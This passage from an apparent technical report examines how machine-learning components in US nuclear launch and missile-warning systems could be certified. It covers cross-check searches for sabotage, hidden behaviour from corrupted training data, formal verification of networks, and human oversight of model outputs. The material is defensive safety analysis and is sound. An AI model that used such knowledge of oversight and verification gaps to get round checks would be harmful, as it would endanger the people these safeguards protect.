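The Air Force also regulates how the barriers work. Before a launch order arrives, the weapon system must not contain enough information to generate a launch. No single operator may be able to send the authorisation or launch command, and every launch control point must be able to block an unauthorised command. If any component in the path of a critical command fails, the system must stay in a safe state or return to one.

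### What the software manual requires

The Department of the Air Force sets the rules for software in its manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020). The manual's central idea is the critical signal, a command or piece of information that helps activate a critical function or make the weapon safe again. Every signal that activates a function must start with a deliberate act by an authorised person. Program offices must trace each signal from that act to its effect on the weapon and list every component along the way.

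The manual mostly concerns the "never" requirement. The Air Force treats the loss of a launch command by software as a reliability problem, but the loss of a command to make the weapon safe (a "safing" command) as a safety problem. The software must therefore require two distinct human actions before it issues the final launch or release signal, but only one to withdraw consent. Safing commands take priority over all other messages, and designers should avoid any system that will prearm a weapon unless someone intervenes.

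Other rules aim to prevent accidental signals. The bit patterns for critical signals must differ enough that two wrong bits can't turn one valid value into another. The message format behind NORAD's false alarms in 1980 would probably have broken this rule. Each critical processor needs a hardware timer that detects when its software has stopped working properly. The software must not contain unused code or be able to modify its own instructions.

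The manual does not mention machine learning, but its definition of software includes configuration files, external parameters and data files that affect what a weapon system does. The weights of a neural network would almost certainly count, so the rules would apply to them even if a developer called them data.

### A second team that looks for hidden functions

The strictest check on this software is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. It applies to any component that can start, alter or validate a critical signal, and to any software that shares memory with such a component. The cross-check team must establish that the software does what it should, as in ordinary testing, and also that it does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety, including anything a saboteur may have added.

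The team can't belong to the same company or government organisation as the developers. It writes its own requirements and procedures for finding sabotage, obtains its own tools and keeps its methods secret from the developers. A former team member can't join the development organisation for at least three years, or for the latest software release cycle if that is longer. The team's fault reports must not reveal which procedure found the fault. If a fault looks like sabotage, the team reports it directly to the Safety Center.

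This secrecy serves the same purpose as keeping test examples out of a model's training data. Developers who know the tests can tailor their software to them, even unintentionally.

At the end, the team compiles the source code itself and compares the result bit for bit with the delivered software. It runs the final tests on hardware equivalent to the real system, or on a simulation it can show to be equivalent. Less critical components get a similar independent evaluation without the search for sabotage. The developers may run the safety tests themselves for changes that seem unlikely to affect critical signals.

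### The unfinished rewrite

In June 2025 the Air Force Safety Center brought together more than 80 specialists for three days to rewrite the manual. The new edition was due later that year, according to the center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), but it does not appear to be out. The public edition is still the one from March 2020, with changes from August 2022.

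It is not known whether the new edition will cover machine learning. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, reports that the aims of the rewrite include keeping up with emerging technology and giving programmes more flexibility, but does not mention AI. The Department of the Air Force's latest policy directive on the subject, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), does not mention AI either.

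Another reason to update the manual is that it quotes four surety standards from an older Pentagon directive, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) has replaced. The new version changes the standards and brings surety and cybersecurity risks together, according to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

There is also pressure to certify software faster. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who heads the Safety Center's weapons division, told the people working on the rewrite that his team wanted to help without "slowing you down". Scanlon (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that software has already delayed Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman.

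### Simulated launches

The Air Force tests the launch controls on real missiles in their silos through Simulated Electronic Launch-Minuteman. Technicians first take a few missiles off alert and make them unable to launch. Crews in the launch control centres or aboard the airborne command post then send launch commands, and the missiles' electronics run through the sequence up to the point where the first engine would ignite.

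A simulated launch tests the crews, the centre's computers, the links to the silos and much of the missile's electronics together, with their real age and wear. It does not test the engines, the flight or the warhead. Test flights from California cover the engines and the flight, using missiles taken from operational silos and fitted with test equipment. A simulated launch may also start with an exercise order under the STRATCOM instruction. Hayes thinks the reliability methods in that instruction could give commanders false confidence.

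Simulated launches mainly test "always". If 300 missiles in a row responded correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. That result would be useful, but it would provide almost no evidence about accidental launches, because every trial would begin with a valid command and technicians would have disabled the function whose accidental operation matters most. Tests of "never" are safer to run on a copy in a laboratory.

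Test equipment is also a hazard. In 1979, simulated data reached NORAD's live display. Under the Department of the Air Force's manual on weapon systems, a fault in test equipment must not be able to operate a critical function. After a successful test, the equipment must confirm and show that the tested component is in a safe state. Test equipment built into the weapon system may not operate any critical function while a nuclear weapon is attached.

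### The loss of contact with 50 missiles

On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the land-based force at the time, for about 45 minutes. Marc Ambinder described the failure in *The Atlantic* that month. The squadron's five launch control centres normally took turns querying the missiles. One centre began querying out of turn, which interfered with the others, and the missiles returned error codes.

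The crews tried their usual fixes, but the errors spread. They then took all five centres offline and restarted them one at a time, leaving the faulty one disconnected. The Air Force later traced the fault to an improperly installed circuit card in one centre's computer. Officials said the airborne launch system could still have launched the missiles.

Five centres provided plenty of redundancy against the loss of one, but much less against this common-mode failure, in which one centre kept transmitting at the wrong time on a shared network. The failure also affected the crews' only continuous source of information about the missiles, so they could not immediately tell whether the missiles, the links or the centres were at fault.

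Monitoring software could help with that diagnosis without machine learning. If each missile dropped out independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance of losing all 50 at once would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A fixed rule could therefore report a shared fault as soon as several missiles returned errors together, and the order in which the errors began could help identify the centre responsible.

A learned model might recognise subtler patterns, but it would have few examples to learn from. An official told Ambinder that similar failures had occurred at the two other missile bases about 12 years earlier. Engineers could generate more examples by inserting timing faults into a copy of the network. They would also have to test the monitor with missing or garbled input, which a real failure of this kind would produce.

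### Which rules a neural network could meet

Engineers often describe neural networks as non-deterministic, which would rule them out for some critical tasks. The Department of the Air Force bans anything that makes the order of execution unpredictable in software that cancels critical signals or sends safing commands. It also requires programs to use the same layout in memory every time they run.

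A frozen network, whose weights no longer change, can meet these rules. It performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so engineers can write it as a short program in C, one of the three languages the manual recommends, and store the weights in read-only memory. They also have to fix the order of the arithmetic, because the order can change the result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics chip that adds numbers in a varying order could therefore push a score across a threshold on one run and not on the next. Doing the sums in a fixed order on a single processor prevents this. A model that chooses its outputs at random, as chatbots often do, would still break the rules.

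The configuration rules are also compatible with a frozen network. The Air Force allows only certified versions into service and can check bit by bit that the installed version is the certified one. A model that kept learning in service would fail this check at once. Retraining in a laboratory is allowed, but the retrained model would be new critical software and need a new cross-check, so frequent updates would be slow and expensive.

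Checking where the weights came from is harder. The cross-check team can compile the program and confirm that the weights match those delivered, but this shows only that nobody changed them after delivery. To check the training, the team would have to repeat it exactly, with the original data, software and random settings. Even a perfect repeat would reproduce any hidden behaviour that came from corrupted data, so the team would also have to examine the training data as closely as it now examines source code.

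Neural networks conflict with the rules on traceability. Developers must trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of software, usually a single function, and reviewers must find the code easy to read. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can point to the lines that stop a launch when consent is missing. A small network with six layers of 50 units has about 13,000 weights, and none of them corresponds to that requirement. The developers could trace the requirement to the whole network and a set of tests, but this would show only that they had considered the requirement.

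The Air Force's preferred check for the rule against unused code is statement coverage, which means running tests until every line of the program has executed at least once. In ordinary software, a line that never runs may be a leftover or something a saboteur has hidden. A neural network runs nearly every line for every input, so a single test can give almost complete coverage. The network then passes the check, even though the test doesn't show how it behaves on other inputs.

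The central requirement of the cross-check is that the software has no unintended function. In a neural network, an unintended function would be a set of inputs that produces a dangerous output, and there would be no separate piece of code for a reviewer to find. Testing can find such inputs but can't show that there are none, though formal verification sometimes can.

These rules don't ban neural networks, because a program office can apply for a deviation from any requirement it can't meet. The office would have to persuade the Safety Center that other evidence is as good as readable code, and no public document describes what that evidence would be for a neural network.

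### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. If X is the set of inputs, f the network and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the property is

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

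The search is possible because, in many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and either passes the sum along if it is positive (on) or outputs zero if it is not (off). Once the verifier has fixed which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly.

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

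Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, x is above 0.5, the second unit is off, and y = 2x − 1, which can't exceed 1. If the first unit is off, y = 1 − 2x, which can't exceed 1 either. These two cases cover every value of x, so they prove the property.

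A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating bounds first. If the bounds show that a unit is on for every input in the range, the verifier can skip every pattern in which that unit is off. If the bounds prove the property for a group of patterns, it can skip the group.

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks, with 300 units each, to replace a table of recommended manoeuvres, cutting the storage needed from about two gigabytes to about three megabytes. The networks used the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, to score five options, such as a strong left turn or no turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked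 ten properties of the networks. One was that the score for "no turn" would stay within a set limit if the other aircraft was far away and much slower. They proved several properties and found counterexamples to others, but their checks timed out on some networks.

Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2024 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, eight teams worked on 20 sets of problems, including some on image classifiers far larger than the ACAS Xu networks. But many of the problems on large networks involve checking only whether a tiny change to one image can alter its label, which is much easier than proving something about every possible image. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

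Machine learning models for missile warning or launch control might be small enough to verify formally. For example, a verifier might be able to prove that a track filter with a few dozen features never removes a track above a certain speed and altitude. If the proof failed, the counterexample would show the developers a track that the filter would remove.

The verifier is also software and can contain errors. Researchers have found errors in established verifiers by testing them on networks with known counterexamples, which the verifiers failed to report. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A cross-check team should therefore use at least two separately written verifiers and test both on networks with planted faults.

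### Why a proof about a network is not enough

Like a certified bound, a proof applies only to the numbers that enter the network, so the filter could still remove a real track if earlier software had miscalculated its altitude. The proof also covers only the properties that someone specified: a filter proven never to remove fast, high tracks might still remove a slow one that matters.

ACAS Xu illustrates the gap. Most of the research proved properties of single decisions, but the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Even under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flew straight, they found encounters that ended in a collision. The system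 could therefore fail even if each network had the properties that researchers had proved.

A further objection to using a neural network in launch controls is that ordinary code can do the same job. To prove that a network never outputs "launch" without a valid order, engineers would have to define a valid order precisely. They could then write the rule as a few lines of code that a reviewer can read. Neural networks are most useful where nobody can write down the rule, such as in telling a dim missile from a fire. People have already written the rules for a launch, so a network would add risk and bring little benefit.

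### Keeping learned components behind a gate

A safer design puts all the critical decisions in a small gate made of ordinary logic and gives learned components no way to operate it. In a simplified version,

launch signal = valid order AND first officer's consent AND second officer's consent AND no fault

Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations, only one of which should produce a signal. A real gate also has to track what has happened so far. With six internal states, it would have 96 combinations of state and input, and testers could still check every one. The Air Force already accepts this kind of evidence elsewhere, allowing software to rearrange data in certain critical memory chips only if the developer has tested every possible combination of addresses.

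The Department of the Air Force describes a similar safeguard as one design option. A small device between the main processor and the critical function checks for a regular "keep alive" message and turns off all critical functions if the messages stop. Designers then have less to prove about the complicated software on the main processor, because a crash leads to a safe state. But the processor can keep sending the messages while making a wrong decision.

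The manual also has detailed rules for separating critical software from software that developers update frequently. The Air Force wrote them for conventional programs, but they would suit learned models that need regular retraining. The critical software must run on a separate processor or in protected memory, and it must not accept data or commands from the frequently updated software. It may send out status reports, but only over a one-way connection and without waiting for a request. If critical signals leave its control, it must encrypt them so that the other software can't read them.

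Under these rules, developers can update the other software without certifying every version, but they must run automated safety tests on each release. The Safety Center can still order a new check of the critical software if many small changes have accumulated around it.

A learned model given a veto over suspicious launches as an added safeguard could also stop a valid order, as could a model that can reject authenticated messages. The veto would also break the separation rule, because the gate would have to accept an input from the model. And if designers relied on the veto to justify weakening another barrier, the model would become part of the safety calculation.

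The rules for warheads also favor simple barriers. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) calls for two independent safety measures against every credible path to an unintended nuclear detonation during work on a nuclear explosive. It gives preference to engineered measures over procedures, and to passive measures over active ones. A neural network would rank below a passive measure such as a gap in a circuit, because it has to run correctly to provide any protection.

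### Influence through maintenance and status data

A one-way connection stops data from flowing back to the critical software, but people can still act on a machine learning model's output. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman maintenance data, which it keeps in 60 separate systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. Such an interface would not connect to the launch controls, but it could affect which parts technicians inspect and replace.

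A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a safety device fails at a rate λ per year and only an inspection can reveal the failure, then with inspections every T years the device is out of order for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

U = λT/2

With a failure rate of 1 per cent a year and annual inspections, U is 0.5 per cent. If the AI tool rates the device as low-risk and technicians start to inspect it every two years, U doubles to 1 per cent. If the same advice applies to two independent devices that protect against the same accident, the chance that both are out of order roughly quadruples. The safety calculation would no longer be correct, even though the critical software had not changed since the Air Force certified it.

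The Air Force could limit this by keeping fixed inspection intervals for any part in the safety calculation and letting the model recommend only extra inspections. Technicians could also inspect a random sample of the parts the model rates as healthy and count the faults it missed.

Machine learning could also affect weapon safety through test equipment. The Department of the Air Force requires independent evaluation of test software that could wrongly pass a damaged component needed to make a weapon safe. A learned model that interpreted test readings would do the same job as that software and should face the same evaluation. The requirement might not cover a model that only summarised old test reports, even though a summary that left out a fault could also lead to a damaged component being passed.

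Status data can also influence launch controls. In 2010, crews took five launch control centres offline because of the error codes they saw. A learned model that filtered those codes could have delayed that decision, or prompted it when nothing was wrong. If simple certified software also displayed the unfiltered codes, crews could check the model's output against them.

A learned model could also write the launch control code. The result would be ordinary software that reviewers could read and trace to its requirements. The Air Force applies its rules to both automatically generated and human-written code, but it does not certify every development tool. If developers used an AI model to write the code and the cross-check team used the same model to examine it, both could overlook the same fault. The team would have to apply the rules on independence, which cover companies, staff and tools,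 to AI models as well.

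## Operators as a check on the model's output

A gate in the launch controls can block an unauthorised order, but not an authorised one that rests on a false warning. American policy relies on people to catch that kind of error. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, promised Congress in his 2025 posture statement to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons (quoted in Mishra and Reiner).

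The word "informing" extends this promise beyond the final decision to launch. It seems to cover assessing a warning, and perhaps also filtering out tracks before an operator sees them. A filter that only flags doubtful tracks would fit the policy more easily.

The quoted policy sets no standard for how many errors the human has to catch. Cotton also wanted AI to "accelerate" human decisions, which could leave less time for checking. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI shortens the time for decisions so much that people have to depend on it. Testing has to measure the operator's error rate, as it does for other parts of the system.

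### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's infrared warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

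Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews for doubting the alarm. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The satellite system had entered service only the year before, and he didn't trust it. The staff watching the satellite images had not seen a missile, and the ground radars had not detected one, though any missiles would still have been too far away for radar. He also said he was never certain, and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

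Petrov's decision is a single trial, although it is often cited as proof that human judgement works. By the formula behind the rule of three, one success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Petrov thought another officer might have passed the warning on, because he had technical training and his colleagues were career soldiers used to following procedure. No one knows what his superiors would have done with the warning.

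Petrov's main reason for doubting the 1983 warning, that it showed only a few missiles, would also have failed in other cases. In November 1979, NORAD's display showed a massive attack, so an officer who dismissed only small attacks would have believed it. The same officer would have dismissed a real attack that began with a few missiles. In both 1979 and 1983, officers were helped by information that the faulty part of the system had not used. The officers in 1979 had direct sensor data, and Petrov knew what the Soviets expected of a war and how short the system's record was.

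### Why people miss rare events

Petrov had to reject a false warning, but on an ordinary day operators have the opposite problem of finding a few real missiles among thousands of false tracks. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner studied a similar task by asking volunteers to search displays that loosely resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed far more targets when targets were rare. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that after many correct answers of "nothing there", people stop searching too soon.

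Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with 20 young adults who looked for tools among other objects. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. Having that option removed most of the extra misses, which suggests that people had often noticed the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted the effect would matter much for radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Wolfe later tested this with Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell in a breast-screening clinic, as he recounts in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The radiologists missed more cancers when the test cases were mixed into their normal work than when they read the same cases in one sitting, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed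 Because They’re Rare* (2011).

The rarity of each type of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which almost never appeared.

| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Luggage-like displays (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 7% (target in half of displays) | 30% (target in 1%) |
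| X-rays of luggage (Scientific American) | 20% (half) | 40% (2%) |
| Tools among objects, no corrections (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% (half) | 31% (2%) |
| Tools among objects, corrections allowed (Fleck and Mitroff) | 4% (half) | 10% (2%) |
| Baggage-screening game (Association for Psychological Science) | 8% (item appears over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15%) |
| Mammograms (WBUR) | 12% (cases read in one sitting) | 30% (same cases in clinic work) |

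The radiologists are the closest match to a warning crew, because they are trained, do the job for real and rarely see a target. But a crew watches moving tracks, works as a team and can return to a track as new detections arrive, so its task is more like the version with corrections, at least for the few minutes that a missile's engine burns. The game suggests that most of the missiles crews miss may be of an unfamiliar type, because crews see short-range missiles fairly often and the unfamiliar type almost never. The same would probably be true of the missiles the filter misses.

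Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The participants worked alone at home and reported on their own thoughts, so the result may not carry over to a crew on shift.

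Attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have had disappointing results. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

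### The case that a filter helps operators

These findings support an argument for filtering. Agahi expects it to let operators rule out false alarms and concentrate on credible threats. John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET that the purpose was to assist people and that he had never heard of replacing them. If the load fell from about nine tracks an hour to two, operators would have more time for each one, and real tracks would make up a larger share of what they see.

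A filter could therefore reduce the total number of misses even if it lost some real tracks itself. Suppose operators miss a share m₀ of real tracks without the filter and m₁ with it, and the filter removes a share f. The filter reduces misses overall if

f + (1 − f)m₁ < m₀

If the filter's shorter list cut the operators' miss rate from 5 to 3 per cent (invented figures), the filter could lose up to about 2 per cent of real tracks before it did more harm than good. This is a serious argument for the filter, and a test of the software alone would not measure this benefit.

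The benefit of the filter depends on operators using the extra time well. Their minds may wander more if they see only one track every half hour, and real tracks would still be only about 0.4 per cent of the total, rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. If the filter flagged only doubtful tracks, real ones would make up an even smaller share of those flagged.

No public study has measured m₀ or m₁ for a missile-warning crew. Testers would need about 1,500 simulated launches with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 3 per cent. They could do this in a simulator by having the same crews work recorded shifts with and without the filter.

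### When people follow or reject a model's advice

Operators may rely too heavily on a model's output, which researchers call automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. People have died as a result of both errors. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

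In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, relied on advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

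Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But many participants had good reason to take advice, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. On average, they got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5.

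In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as skill and AI background.

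Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Relying more on a tested system would be sensible in service, but in the experiment, advice described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as other advice.

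The paper also gives an algorithm aversion rate of about 45 per cent for both groups, but this is probably much too high. Correct advice came in only about half the trials, so a 45 per cent rate would require the cadets to have started with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of those trials, yet they got 77 per cent right in practice. The count seems to include trials in which people already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

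Cadets resemble a warning crew more than the general public does, but they had no experience of the job and nothing at stake beyond a small course bonus. The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. A track filter's most dangerous mistake is failing to raise an alert, which leads to an error of omission, in which the person does nothing. Kahn and colleagues could not test this because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

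### When operator and model make the same mistakes

A human check is most valuable when the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real missile tracks come from dim missiles (all figures here are invented). The model misses 40 per cent of the dim ones and 0.1 per cent of the others, about 21 in total. An operator working alone misses 60 per cent of the dim ones and 1 per cent of the others, about 40 in total.

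A tester who multiplied the overall miss rates would get 0.021 × 0.04, and would expect the pair to lose fewer than one track in 1,000. But nearly all the model's misses are dim missiles, which the operator also finds hard:

| | Dim missiles | Other missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tracks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the model | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Missed by both, if their errors were unrelated | – | – | 0.8 |
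| Missed by both, in this example | 12 | 0.01 | 12 |

The operator recovers only nine of the 21 tracks, so the pair loses 12, about 14 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Correlated errors between two sensors undermine a cross-check in the same way. The pair loses more tracks if the model's output influences the operator. If a label of "probably false" raised the operator's miss rate on dim missiles from 60 to 80 per cent, the pair would lose 16 tracks.

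Radar data would help the operator check the model's output, but a better display of the same infrared data would not help much. Asking the operator to judge a track before seeing the model's answer would also help, although it would use up some of the time the filter was meant to save.

### Testing operators and model together

Testers can measure how often the model and crew together miss a missile by injecting simulated missiles into the stream of tracks and counting how many the crew reports. Airport X-ray machines already test screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. On a live warning display, simulated missiles could be mistaken for a real attack, as happened in November 1979, so either the software must block reports of them from leaving the room or the test must run on a separate copy of the system.

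Injecting simulated missiles also changes the crew performance that testers are trying to measure. If testers add 30 a month to the 1,300 or so tracks that pass the filter, the share of apparently real tracks rises from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent, and crews would probably do better than in normal service. Even at that rate, testers would need ten months without a miss to put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the crews' miss rate. Injection does not necessarily make people better at the job either. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each image.

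A test of the human check also needs cases that the model gets wrong. Testers should use simulated missiles that the model actually misclassifies. Reversing the model's answer on random tracks, much as Horowitz and Kahn randomised their advice, is easier but overstates how well operators catch errors, because real model errors tend to fall on difficult tracks and random ones mostly fall on easy tracks.

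They can then measure how often operators override the model. A single override rate means little, since a low one could reflect either an excellent model or an inattentive crew. Testers need the share of wrong answers that operators correct (c) and the share of right answers that they wrongly reverse (w). If the model's error rate is e, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose operators correct 60 per cent of the model's errors and reverse 5 per cent of its right answers. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the operators reduce the error rate to 8.5 per cent. If it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, they raise the error rate to about 5.4 per cent, because they see far more right answers than wrong ones. This calculation treats all errors as equal. A warning crew might reasonably accept many extra false tracks to recover one real missile, so testers should calculate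 the error rate separately for real and false tracks.

The same test should measure response time, because a correction after the deadline is still a miss. Testers can record how long operators take to catch each planted error and report the share caught within one minute, two minutes and so on. They should repeat the test with many tracks arriving at once. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered about a quarter of a second faster just before missing a rare target than before finding one, so a crew that is speeding up may also be getting less careful.

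Trust is well calibrated when operators rely on the model more in cases where it is more often right. Suppose a model is right on 99 per cent of the tracks it scores as near certain and 70 per cent of those it scores as doubtful. Operators who accept 95 per cent of its answers in both groups are ignoring the score. If they instead accept far fewer of the doubtful answers, they are using the score, and testers can then check whether the answers they reject are wrong.

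A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew that has just trained with many planted errors may therefore catch far more than the same crew after six months in which the filter appeared to make no mistakes. Testers should plant some errors after a long quiet period, and again after each update, when operators may still be watching for the old version's mistakes.

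## Who accepts the evidence, and on what argument

Somebody has to decide whether the results from tests of the model, the sensors, the links and the crew together justify putting a component into service. Richard and colleagues distinguish between testers, who produce data, evaluators, who judge the data against stated criteria, and an authority, usually outside the test organisation, that decides whether to field the system. The authority also weighs military need, cost and schedule, so it may accept a system with known faults or refuse one that passed its tests.

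The authority to accept the evidence differs between parts of the system. The Air Force Safety Center oversees launch software under its safety manual, and STRATCOM's instruction SI 526-01 governs how the services report whether orders get through. The Space Force decides whether to accept the evidence for a track filter, and it has not published the miss rate it would accept.

### An assurance case for a track filter

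An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues worry most about the argument, because a team can have a clear claim and many test results without examining whether the results support the claim.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, proposes a standard top claim for military AI. The claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. For a hypothetical filter that moves doubtful tracks to a second list on the operator's display, the top claim could be that a crew using the filter will miss no more real launches than a crew without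 it, and will have less than half as many tracks on its main list. The table breaks this claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The filter rarely moves a real track to the second list | Recorded tracks from a later year than the training data | There are few real tracks, and many come from the same missiles |
| Crews use the time they save to find more real tracks | Simulator shifts with and without the filter | Crews may behave differently on a quiet night |
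| The filter copes with launches unlike those in the logs | Simulated missiles added to real recordings | The simulated missiles may be wrong |
| Crews stop relying on the filter when conditions leave its scope | Exercises with planted drift and unfamiliar tracks | A new missile may look familiar |
| The installed model is the one the testers examined, and its training data were sound | Bit-by-bit comparison and records of the data's origin | Nobody may have noticed a corrupted source |

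The whole case can be much weaker than any of its parts. If the evidence for each of the five sub-claims has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that the evidence for at least one is misleading could be as high as 25 per cent. To keep that overall chance to 5 per cent, the developers would need to reduce the chance for each sub-claim to 1 per cent. With 83 independent real tracks and no misses, this stricter standard raises the upper bound on the filter's miss rate from 3.6 to 5.4 per cent.

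The third sub-claim is the weakest step because it assumes that an enemy's missiles would look much the same to the filter as the simulated ones. No test result can support that assumption for a missile that American sensors have never recorded. The Department of Defense also warns in its 2025 testing guidebook that a simulation accredited for ordinary software needs new validation before testers use it for machine learning, because a learned model can respond to fine details in the data that people and conventional programs ignore.

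The developers could repair the argument by limiting the claim to single launches of known missile types. Recorded launches would then be good evidence. But the case would cover only the filter's daily use and exclude a large nuclear attack, the event that matters most. It would then depend heavily on the fourth sub-claim, that crews notice in time that the filter is operating outside that scope.

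Changing the design would probably help more than further testing. A fixed rule could keep every track above a certain speed and altitude on the main list, whatever score the model gave it. Engineers could then prove that the filter never moves such a track off the list. The argument would no longer depend on how the model treats unfamiliar missiles above those thresholds, though it would still depend on earlier software calculating speed and altitude correctly.

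### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to enter service, so they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, has criticised safety cases for this reason and argues that engineers should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

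In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. A safety case completed not long before had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that work on the safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. People would be tempted to make the same assumption about a track filter that had apparently made no mistakes for several years.

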